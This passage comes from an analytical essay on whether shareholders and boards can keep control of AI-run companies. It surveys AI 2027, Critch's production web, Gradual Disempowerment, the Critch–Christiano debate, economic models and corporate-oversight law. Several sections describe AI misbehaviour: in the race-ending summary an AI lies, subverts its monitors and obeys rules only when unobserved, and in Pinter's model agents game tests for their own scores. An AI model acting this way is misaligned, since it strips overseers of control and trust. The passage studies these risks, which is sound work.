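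She also gave reasons why power might stay spread out. Runaway progress may never happen, or rivals may catch up quickly. Competition could keep the best AI available to ordinary customers, and AI could help many people act together. Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful today. These are substantial reasons to doubt that a small group will win, but only the last gives shareholders possible allies.

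### What ordinary shareholders would need to stop it

Shareholders would have to find out what was happening while they could still act. In *AI 2027*, only the committee, its staff and their AI assistants can read the members' records, and the company releases an AI to the public with undisclosed instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. In Hadshar's scenario, shareholders who rely on AI for advice would face the same problem. Shareholders can normally veto a merger like the one between Apex and its rival, but most people's personal AI advisers are versions of the two companies' own models, and they argue persuasively that the merger is good for the country.

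The legal process is also too slow. Thirteen months must pass before a Delaware court can order a shareholder meeting, but OpenBrain takes only five months to get from its deal with the five rivals to superhuman AI. Shareholders could act faster by collecting written consents, as Blasius did, if the company's charter allowed it. They would also need shares with enough votes to matter, which founders often keep for themselves.

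A successful vote would then have to change what the AI does. The AI's specification would have to recognize the newly elected board and rank no committee of outsiders above it, and somebody would have to enforce the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues think Congress could do little against a united committee whose AI systems ran the government, industry and the military. If the committee split, Congress could have real influence, because neither side could use all of the AI against it. Shareholders would probably need the same kind of split, and a court or Congress to take their side.

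Government supervision could help shareholders keep control, but it could also put a small group in power. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently worried government could stop a chief executive from making AI loyal to himself, starting with rules that force AI companies to be more open about their work. Hadshar warned Qureshi that such oversight also makes it easier for officials to abuse their position. In the slowdown ending, government intervention puts the committee above the shareholders.

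OpenBrain's shareholders may not want to stop the committee, since it is making them rich. The shareholders of the five rival companies have a much stronger motive. They can normally veto a sale of substantially all of their company's assets. Handing over the computing power might count as such a sale for a company that does only AI, but probably not for a large conglomerate. The President's order might override the veto anyway. These shareholders' best chance would be to go to court before the computing power changed hands, because afterward their companies would have little left that the committee needed.

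## The view that owners themselves are sidelined

In the third ending, shareholders lose their power without any person or committee gaining it. Owners who let AI do the work have only delegated their power if they can still dismiss the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing their influence with no realistic way to get it back. The stories differ on when owners reach that point, and in some of them the owners are richer than ever when they do.

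### When the shareholder is a machine

Scott Alexander described an early version of this view in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots. Each replacement raises profits, and the shareholders still own the company.

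Human shareholders lose control at the next step, when an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company. By then the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Alexander thought such funds might outcompete human ones, partly because hedge fund managers keep a large cut of the gains. If the same thing happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold to one another, and the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

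Alexander himself raised the obvious objection that somebody has to put up the money for the first fund. However many funds own other funds, the chain should end with people, whom he called the "stockholders of last resort". He made a similar argument about customers. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones could sell to those companies, and so on. Two companies could in theory form a closed loop, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to get steel, but nobody has a reason to fund such a loop, so it would have to arise by accident.

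This is a good argument that the money still belongs to people, but a weaker one that people still decide, because every layer between them and the company may distort what they want. Alexander worried that if each of a hundred layers is slightly off, the last could be very far off. If each layer preserves 99 percent of the owners' wishes that reach it, about 37 percent (0.99^100) remain after a hundred layers. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent remain.

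These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the errors add up and that no owner checks the result. Owners can easily check whether money arrives, so a long chain may pass on the wish for profit almost perfectly while losing every other wish, including some so obvious that nobody wrote them down. In one of Alexander's examples, a company destroys South America because this increases shareholder value. Many of its shareholders die, but keeping them alive was not part of its goal.

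He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it. He thought something like his story was likely only if AI reached human level without such a sudden jump and the economy grew fast.

### Companies that trade only with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a worse outcome that doesn't require automated shareholders. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he uses the term "production web" for a network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need human firms.

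In the first version, 1a, several technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The software soon manages the staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than human firms can. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits.

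Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its industry, but its true objectives lie in a large, opaque network of parameters that its developers trained to produce good business results. The directors are worried and overwhelmed, and cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts can't help, because goods are cheap and plentiful and nobody can show that consumers have been harmed. By the time everyone understands that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies' facilities and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

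Shareholders do not appear in this version, but they could do little. If they elected new directors, those directors would know no more than the old ones, and if they insisted on human managers, the company would fall behind its rivals. Their last real opportunity comes while the companies still need suppliers, banks or customers outside the web, because those outsiders could refuse to deal with the companies.

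Critch retells the story with different details to show that they matter little. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. In version 1b, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In 1c, some banks automate too, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend, why they spend it and how society benefits. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind, and the directors end up as confused as before.

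Version 1c is the most useful of the three for shareholders, because they would probably ask for better reporting first. In the story, this fails because countries compete to demand less reporting. Critch assumes in all three versions that nobody can read the companies' objectives, so they cannot show that competition alone would produce the same outcome. He and the AI researcher Paul Christiano have debated whether it would.

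The events of version 1d take place within about two years, and shares play a direct part in them. A fictional company releases software for building decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on software instead of managers. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60. Between the sixth and twelfth months, one that has made a fortune on the stock market buys controlling stakes in many major real estate companies. It builds free homes on a huge scale and gives many existing homeowners cars, yachts or new houses so that they won't press for regulation. In the second year, DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories.

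Shareholder votes work here as they are meant to under company law, except that software decides how to cast them. The previous owners presumably sold willingly for a good price. Delaware's rule that directors must be human would not have protected the remaining shareholders, because the DAO could elect people who follow its advice. The DAO would need only a legal entity, or a cooperative person, to hold the shares.

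The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate form for AI agents, called the A-corp, that would make it easier for human owners to be sidelined. The paper acknowledges that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and might lead to AI controlling much of the economy. It responds that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the power to vote and regulate.

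That safeguard fails in a later story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). Robots become legal persons, and in 2030 they join the workforce with pledges to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators and early supporters. Some countries ban owning sufficiently intelligent machines as a form of slavery, so owners lose their assets through laws that many people support on moral grounds. A few people still matter economically because they own robots where the law allows it, but stock indexes increasingly reflect industries in which robots serve robots. Humans also become a minority of the electorate.

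### Rich owners in an economy that doesn't need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) turned such stories into a general argument. It claims that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. That need is easy to overlook because every economy so far has had it. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and labor has received about 60 percent of the economy's output for over a century. If AI does the work, wages stop supporting that spending, and companies have less reason to produce what households want.

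Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich by owning shares in place of earning wages. In the scenario they call relative disempowerment, people have plenty of money, but AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions. Almost all economic activity might eventually consist of building computers and running calculations for purposes that mean nothing to humans. People would not be able to detect this from the usual economic statistics, because output would be rising sharply.

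In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to buy necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If an owner's income from shares grows tenfold while the price of farmland grows a hundredfold, she can afford only a tenth as much land as before and may have trouble buying food.

The argument is weakest on how AI systems would come to hold so much wealth, which is the question that matters most to shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues say that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves" and cite Alexander's 2016 essay. One of his examples was a ride-hailing program that takes a small cut of each fare and uses it to pay anyone who supplies computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but there would be no company to close. The example shows that a firm could exist without shareholders, but it doesn't explain why such firms would displace the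 ones that people own.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks why, if people no longer earn wages, all income wouldn't go to the owners of capital, who are human. He sees two possible answers. AI systems might gain the right to earn and keep money, or they might manage people's money without properly representing them. He does not think competition favors AI ownership, since a person can let an AI make as much money as possible, without any oversight, and still own the proceeds. He therefore expects a few people to end up with great power. He guesses that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI that does what people want.

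Zvi had already argued in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that owners will increasingly let AI systems act alone, because an AI that has to wait for approval loses to one that doesn't. He thought the original argument left this premise unstated. In his view, owners can lose control without the AI systems disobeying, revolting or conspiring. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. Cowen expected lasting checks and balances, since AI systems in China and America seemed unlikely to collude. Zvi replied that rivalry among AI systems would not protect people, just as rivalry among people does not protect monkeys.

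Davidson and Zvi disagree less than they seem to if one separates income from control. Letting an AI run a company freely does not transfer ownership to it, so Davidson has a good case that owners would still receive the income. But an owner who can never interfere without losing too much has lost her control rights in practice, as Zvi expects. She then owns the company in name only and depends on the AI and the government to keep paying her.

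Two of the paper's writers have since focused on that dependence. In August 2025, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, why human ownership wasn't a strong protection. Duvenaud replied that owners might become a "useless head of state" of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's. He compared them to the landed aristocracy, and to kings who once owned everything and became figureheads. He thinks life could be luxurious for a long time, until the economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Others might then object to a family keeping an acre when the same resources could support millions of digital minds.

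Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever. The comparison with kings also only partly supports the view, because some kings lost power in open conflict. Charles I of England was executed after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Owners who lost power this way would see the conflict coming, whereas the gradual story depends on their not noticing.

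In February 2026, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, criticized economists in *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, citing Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example of work that assumes too much. He wants economists to state whether the AI systems in their models own capital and whether those systems spend it on their own ends, which would make them consumers. An analysis that depends on ten independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely to be right, has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding (0.6^10).

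That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, and it can also be used against Kulveit's own forecast. The forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, governments ceasing to answer to citizens, and people failing to coordinate in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) says such accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### Trillionaires who control nothing

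In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not slow down when its staff suspect their AI is lying. Kokotajlo and colleagues think December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of control. By mid-2028 the newest AI, Agent-5, still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its advice, and it has completely subverted the older systems that monitor it.

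In the scenario, Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and by late 2029 the early investors are trillionaires. Their success makes it easy to win approval for more zones. Managers and leaders keep their roles, but only as a "charade". The Dow passes one million, roughly 25 times its level when the scenario came out in April 2025. In mid-2030, the AI that has replaced both Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are too much of an obstacle.

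The owners in this scenario lose control about two years before their wealth peaks. Share prices don't reflect this loss because they depend on what buyers expect, and most buyers believe the AI is loyal. An investor who became suspicious in 2029 could sell at a high price, but she would still have to spend the dollars in the same AI-run economy.

### Competition, unreadable operations and AI with its own aims

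The stories attribute owners' loss of control to three causes, in different proportions. Owners who keep humans in charge are at a competitive disadvantage. Owners cannot know what a company is doing and why, because its operations are unreadable. AI systems may also have aims of their own and so lack intent alignment, which means trying to do what the person or body they work for wants.

| Story | Competition | Unreadable operations | AI with its own aims |
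|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy | Makes automated managers and funds attractive | Long chains of owners can hide how far a company has drifted | Goals drift, or companies follow them too literally |
| Production web | The main cause, according to Critch | Directors cannot tell what their companies are for | Training produces objectives that nobody chose |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The main cause | Markets become too fast and complex for people | Not required |
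| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Discourages the company and the government from slowing down | The AI subverts its monitors | The decisive cause |

One way to tell the causes apart is to remove each in turn. If Agent-5 actually shared its owners' goals, the race ending would no longer lead to human extinction, though a few people might still use the AI to take power. Without competition, a single company could still lose control to a disloyal AI. If its owners could detect the AI's aims early enough, they might shut it down, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. But the owners in *Gradual Disempowerment* might understand everything and still give up control, because the first company to stop would lose out to its competitors.

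Company operations that people can't understand can also do damage when no AI is plotting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes companies in which people set the goals, machines do the work and a shrinking group of overstretched people vouches for the results. The predicted result is a "Hollow Economy", where measured output is high but people get little real value from it. Companies keep the gains from automation while others bear the risk of disaster. A shareholder might at first prefer such a company, since checking the work properly would reduce its profits.

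The remedy depends on why owners lose control. Owners facing competition would need an agreement or a law that also binds their rivals. Owners who cannot understand a company's operations need better audits and explanations, and owners whose AI has its own aims need better alignment research. Competition threatens owners' control long before it threatens their income. An AI with its own aims can take both, though it may keep paying owners for years.

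Owners could test their control by ordering something that costs the company money, such as a special dividend or the closure of a profitable factory. If the AI managers refused, the owners would know that their control rights had failed. If the managers complied and the company lost ground to its rivals, the main problem would be competition. But compliance would not prove that the AI was loyal, because Agent-5 also follows the rules most of the time and breaks them only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

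## Can competition strip owners of control if each firm's AI obeys them?

Suppose every company's AI sincerely tries to do what the company's owners want. Andrew Critch thinks competition alone could still take control away from the owners. Paul Christiano thinks owners could lose control this way only if their AI had never really obeyed them. The two debated this in 2021 in the comments under Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and several other researchers joined in.

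### The argument over check-ins

Critch's post describes competition as a control loop, like a thermostat, that keeps the economy moving toward automation no matter which company hesitates. He concludes that fixing one AI or one company at a time may not be enough, and may even be harder than changing the rules for everyone.

Christiano thought the story skipped a step. A company whose AI serves its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as any rival. Competition may dictate how the company produces things, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds, so he asked how the company would lose the ability to hand them to its shareholders. He also asked why an obedient AI chief executive wouldn't warn its board where things were heading, since the story ends in a disaster that no board wants.

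Critch described how company boards could lose control even if their AIs obey every order. At first, the directors meet regularly with the AI chief executive and correct it when its decisions depart from what they want. These meetings slow the company down, and each board fears that its rivals will hold fewer of them, so it holds fewer too and tells its AI not to wait. The AI may warn the directors that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to strike a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes companies replacing human managers to avoid an immediate economic disadvantage, without meaning to surrender authority.

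Christiano disagreed that such an AI is obedient. He considered an AI misaligned if it behaves well only while somebody can check, or if you have to check on it every day to stop it from taking your property and refusing to give it back. He thought these were central examples of what alignment researchers are trying to prevent, and that Critch's story was dangerous exactly to the extent that they occurred in it.

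This is partly a disagreement about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that tiny shortfalls compound, as when 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. Christiano accepts that framing, but says the shortfall in the story is large, because the AI systems know they could do much better for their owners and don't care.

The rest of the disagreement depends on what goes wrong when the board skips a check-in. The AI might stop trying to do what the directors want, or it might still try but have to guess what that is. If it had to choose between a cheap factory site beside a lake and a more expensive one elsewhere, a faithful AI would guess which the owners prefer, tell them what it had done and favor choices they could reverse. It would make some mistakes, but it would still pay a dividend or close the factory when told to.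 Bad guesses could therefore disappoint the owners, but they don't explain how the owners could lose the power to call a meeting. Christiano has the better argument on this point.

Critch's account is more convincing about irreversible decisions and about the effects on directors themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems erodes the mental abilities people need to oversee them. A board that seldom checks its AI's decisions could keep its right to intervene but lose the judgment to use it well.

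Another commenter asked why the AI chief executives wouldn't arrange the missing agreement themselves. The commenter suggested that several of them could separately warn their boards and then approach rival companies with a plan. Critch replied elsewhere in the thread that an obedient AI isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. A different commenter imagined two AI systems that give 90 percent of the weight in their decisions to human values and 10 percent to controlling resources. These systems might still ruin the Earth by fighting over resources, the commenter wrote, but systems this bad at bargaining would probably be bad at acquiring resources too.

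### Whether governments would step in

The researcher Carl Shulman thought a few governments could stop this loss of control even if company boards couldn't. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion, of a world total of roughly $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders in advance that the race was going to kill them along with everyone else. Shulman expected leaders to respond as they have to the danger of nuclear war, which threatens their own lives, rather than as they have to climate change. He thought AI that tries to help and doesn't lie would remove well over half of the risk.

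Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology until humanity died out against its will, and he asked Shulman for his own estimate. Critch put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, but thought they probably wouldn't. Another commenter suggested that leaders might trust AI with military bargaining because it was excellent at everything else, and find out too late that it was bad at bargaining. Shulman replied that an AI good enough to be put in charge of nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a disaster.

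Critch's 10 percent is a personal judgment, not the result of a model. Shulman's argument is a good reason to doubt extinction, but a much weaker reason to think shareholders would keep control. Political leaders want to survive, but they have no comparable interest in keeping shareholder votes effective. If owners became rich but powerless, an honest adviser would have no emergency to report. A government that did intervene might also take control for itself, as officials partly do in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

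### How fast a company that pays its owners falls behind

Critch also claims that companies whose only purpose is growth tend to outcompete companies that spend money on people. This tendency can be called reinvestment pressure, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how strong it is.

Suppose two funds each earn 30 percent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other pays its owners one percentage point and so grows by 29 percent. After n years, the size of the second fund relative to the first is (1.29/1.30)^n, which takes about 90 years to fall to one half. By then the paying fund would be about nine billion times its original size, so growth at this rate would almost certainly have ended long before. A larger payout makes a much bigger difference:

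| What the fund pays out each year | Its yearly growth | Its size relative to a fund that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point of its 30 percent return | 29% | halves in about 90 years |
| 10 percentage points | 20% | halves in under 9 years |
| Half of its return | 15% | halves in under 6 years |
| A fixed 1, from a fund that starts at 100 | close to 30% after a few years | settles about 3% behind |

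The last row best fits an owner whose needs don't grow with her wealth. At a 30 percent return, 3.33 set aside at the start would cover a payment of 1 at the end of every year forever, so making these payments never sets the fund back more than starting with 3.33 less would. That setback is small only if the payment is small compared with the fund. At the same return, a retired person who starts with $200,000 and draws $50,000 a year ends up 83 percent behind somebody who draws nothing, although her savings still grow.

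In a similar example, Christiano said that if the average saver saves 99 percent of her income and he saves 95 percent, his share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. He was too pessimistic, because his share falls by only about 31 percent if growth is proportional to saving. He added that taxes typically move far more wealth than this from high savers to low savers, and that war takes wealth from its owners much faster than differences in saving do.

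Even these figures overstate the danger to owners as a group, because owners can invest their dividends in other companies, and only the money they spend stops growing. A company that pays dividends may therefore shrink relative to its rivals while its owners' wealth keeps pace with everyone else's.

Shulman had earlier illustrated the argument about cost with an extreme example, in which two civilizations race to colonize the universe. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. The first can send out probes that spread as fast as possible and start creating happy lives only when there is nowhere left to go. The extra instructions might slow its probes by a trillionth, so that they travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the others travel 10 billion. Similarly, an owner could let her company reinvest everything now and pay her later.

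This plan barely slows growth, but somebody has to remember the original purpose and be able to act on it. The economist Robin Hanson commented that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman expected digital error correction to keep the probes' instructions intact. A shareholder who defers her dividends for decades similarly needs control rights that still work when she asks for the money.

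Critch agreed that looking after people costs very little in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when several powers are racing and the most ruthless companies might pull ahead quickly. Christiano asked where their advantage would come from, since people who want influence later can reinvest nearly as much as anybody else. They can do so because a small part of their wealth would be enough to give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living.

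Critch replied with a story about two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them, and its companies do so well that they give the whole culture an edge. The other culture then copies these companies or invests in them. Because these companies have similar aims, they might also cooperate with each other better than the divided humans do. Christiano wanted a concrete example and asked why American makers of some product would share their methods with Chinese makers, when a company that gives its methods away loses out to one that sells them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This gives companies a reason to trade, but it doesn't show that trade makes them loyal to one another against their owners. Critch planned to clear up the confusion in a later post, and the thread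 left the point unsettled.

The arithmetic does support Critch in one respect, because letting owners make decisions may hold a company back much more than paying them does. If waiting for human approval cut a company's growth from 30 to 15 percent, the company would fall behind as fast as a fund that gives away half of its return. The boards in Critch's story cut meetings for this reason, and they could do so without reducing dividends. Early on, competition could therefore weaken owners' control rights while leaving their cash-flow rights almost untouched.

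### When the share price rises and shareholders lose

Christiano asked how a company would lose the goal of benefiting its shareholders. One commenter in the thread doubted that companies have this goal even now. They are supposed to maximize the value of their shares, which isn't always good for the people who own them. A company might poison the town where its shareholders live, or lock them in as customers and overcharge them. It might gain a little by destroying a rival that its shareholders also own, leaving their portfolios worth less overall.

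The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) use a small model to make a related point in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. A company chooses between a clean and a dirty way of working. The dirty way earns more but harms other people, and shareholders care about this harm to some extent. A shareholder votes for the clean way if the weight she puts on the harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the profit the company would give up.

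Suppose a firm can operate in a dirty way that earns $100 million and does $30 million of damage, or a clean way that earns $90 million and does none. Any shareholder who gives the damage more than a third of the weight she gives her own money will vote for the clean way. A board that maximizes market value will choose the dirty way, even if every shareholder would vote against it.

Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where shareholders can give the money just as well themselves. The argument fails when a company can do harm that nobody can undo at a similar price. In their example, a shop sells high-capacity gun magazines, and stopping the sales may do more good than paying out the profits for shareholders to spend on gun control. The production web is a more extreme case, because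 shareholders could not use their dividends to replace the farmland and oxygen that run out.

Shareholders may also fail to punish a company for this kind of harm. In the model, people feel responsible for damage only when they have a say in it. Someone who would vote for the clean option will still pay full price for shares in a dirty company if she had no say in its choice. Ruthless companies would then have no trouble raising money, even from people who disapprove of them.

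An AI told to maximize the share price could therefore hurt its shareholders while obeying its instructions. Christiano would probably answer that an AI which tries to do what shareholders want would notice when raising the price conflicts with that. But shareholders' wishes differ and change, so the AI would have to ask them. Hart and Zingales recommend shareholder votes on company policy for this purpose, and *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) sets out how companies could pursue shareholder welfare in practice. Shareholder votes take time, so they face the same competitive pressure as Critch's check-ins.

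### What newer models add

Ely and Szentes (2023) were the first economists to model part of this dispute, in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, profit-seeking companies use AI partly to produce more AI, which makes it possible for machines to steer production toward making more of themselves. Markets can keep such machines out if buyers can see perfectly what each machine does. Otherwise, these machines spread, and the only stable outcome cuts human consumption to catastrophic levels.

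The closest model of reinvestment pressure is a farming game in Chassang (2026), *Interactive Alignment*. AI agents run 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and must trade with each other to brew beer. Each agent then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die, and new ones go to the surviving lines in proportion to what they invested. The agents follow short written constitutions, which they revise after each round, and a quarter of the farms on average also have one principle rewritten from scratch. The initial constitutions require agents to give humans at least half of the beer, but one version lowers the minimum to 30 percent when the trading partner doesn't commit to sharing.

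Chassang compared four starting constitutions over 100 rounds, with ten runs of each:

| Starting rule on trade | Share of beer that went to humans | Beer that humans received | Trades that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Refuse partners who don't share with humans | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective themselves | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
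| As above, but relax the rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Plain generosity disappeared fastest. Refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline, but it also wasted crops, so the strictest rule gave humans hardly more beer than the simpler one. The flexible rule did best because its followers gave up less growth when they were losing. Sharing still declined under all four rules, and under the first three, humans received only about 6 percent of the beer in the last 20 rounds. The agents' promises to humans became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes on which seeds grew best, but the agents rarely became openly selfish.

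This looks much like Critch's gradual slide, but the game favors his argument, partly because giving away half of the output is a very heavy burden, comparable to the third row of the earlier table. Chassang also derives a formula for a simpler version in which farms are either strict sharers or selfish and rarely switch type. With 100 farms, if sharers give away half of their beer, the population ends up selfish practically all the time. If they give away only 1 percent, sharers are in charge about 27 percent of the time. With 1,000 farms, even giving away 1 percent leaves sharers in charge almost none of the time.

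The other feature is that no human can correct the agents once the game begins. Their instructions change by themselves, so the game cannot show what happens when AI stays obedient. Christiano would call the drifting farms misaligned. But *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that agents answering arithmetic problems for a living also developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. Those agents competed blindly, so market selection can produce misaligned AI even when the agents have no opportunity to scheme.

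Competition can also discourage AI agents from neglecting their owners' interests. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) models an AI agent that cares partly about its company's profits and partly about a score of its own, which it might raise by passing a test without doing the real work. If agents everywhere divert computing power to their scores, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make additional useful work more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. This effect weakens if the diversion also risks a disaster that would destroy profits but leave the scores intact, and the economy can then get stuck with a lot of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now. That is weak evidence, and the wage effect would presumably matter less in companies with hardly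 any human workers.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that competition among AI systems for human cooperation increases the share humans receive, but that this cooperation becomes worthless once AI no longer depends on people, however many AI systems there are. Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar result in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. AI systems that share technology can all fail at once, and if humans restore the helpful ones first, being helpful insures a system against such a failure. This advantage disappears when AI can repair itself, or when people can't tell which systems were helpful.

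Lo and Zhao also find that checking can die out, because the people who do it carry the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Small shareholders already face this problem. An investor who owns a thousandth of the shares and pays for an audit gets only a thousandth of what it saves.

In each of these models, the AI has its own aims, acquires them through mutation, or stops needing people. None shows owners losing their income to AI that still tries to serve them, which supports Christiano's claim that owners of truly obedient AI would still get paid. Critch's claim still holds in a narrower form, because competition affects how much companies spend on keeping their AI obedient and on asking owners what they want. A company that spends less on both may do better for years before anyone notices the harm. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that methods for making individual AI systems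 do what their designers intend will not be enough.

Pinter's model gives some support to rules that bind every company. People can gain if all companies together shift a little of their spending from AI capacity to verifying what their AI does. A company that did this alone would bear the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit. If all companies spend more on verification rather than shifting existing spending, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit.

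## Can boards, auditors and owners understand an AI-run company?

More spending on verification helps owners only if somebody can understand what a company's AI is doing. Legibility is how well an outsider, such as a director, auditor or owner, can understand what a company is doing and why. Human-run companies aren't very legible. Few shareholders know what their companies did last week, and the chief executive of a large company knows only a small part of it. The law deals with this by requiring companies to keep records and making particular people responsible for checking them. An AI-run company might keep far better records, but it would have almost nobody who could be held responsible for them.

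### What directors and auditors check now

The leading case on directors' duty to monitor is *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had pleaded guilty over payments to doctors and had to pay about $250 million. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have noticed the wrongdoing. Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law, but he called this kind of claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors are liable for failing to monitor only if they set up no such system or knowingly fail to oversee the one they have.

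The duty still has some force. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, the same court let a shareholder's suit go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), because the board allegedly had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Managers had received alarming test results, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors knew about them.

A board could meet this standard without understanding its AI-run firm. If the directors installed an AI compliance monitor, read its reports and followed up on its warnings, a court would probably find that they had acted in good faith, even if the monitor missed most of what went wrong. Delaware requires directors to be human, but not managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery ruled that a company's officers owe a duty of oversight too. AI managers owe no legal duties, so replacing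 officers with AI leaves shareholders with fewer people to sue.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The statute refers to persons, so an AI's briefing may not count as an expert's report, though it might count as one of the company's records.

Auditors check the financial statements and promise only reasonable assurance that these contain no major errors. An auditor tests whether sales are real by picking some entries in the ledger and looking for the order, delivery note and payment behind each one. To find debts that the company left out, the auditor starts with documents and checks whether the ledger records them. If one entry in a thousand is false, a random sample of 60 has about a 6 percent chance of including a false one (1 − 0.999^60). Auditors therefore concentrate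 on large or unusual entries. They also test internal controls, such as a rule that whoever orders goods may not approve the payment.

Wirecard, a German payments company run entirely by people, is a useful baseline for judging oversight of AI-run companies. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for a decade. For several years EY had accepted documents and screenshots that came through a trustee instead of asking the bank. When EY contacted the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money, they replied that the documents were fake. By then an in-house lawyer had leaked internal papers to the *Financial Times*.

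Human oversight failed for years, mostly because the auditor trusted evidence that had passed through people it should not have trusted. The fraud came to light because an employee talked and outsiders had their own records. An AI-run firm would still use outside banks, at least at first, but it might have no employees who could talk.

### Businesses that AI already runs

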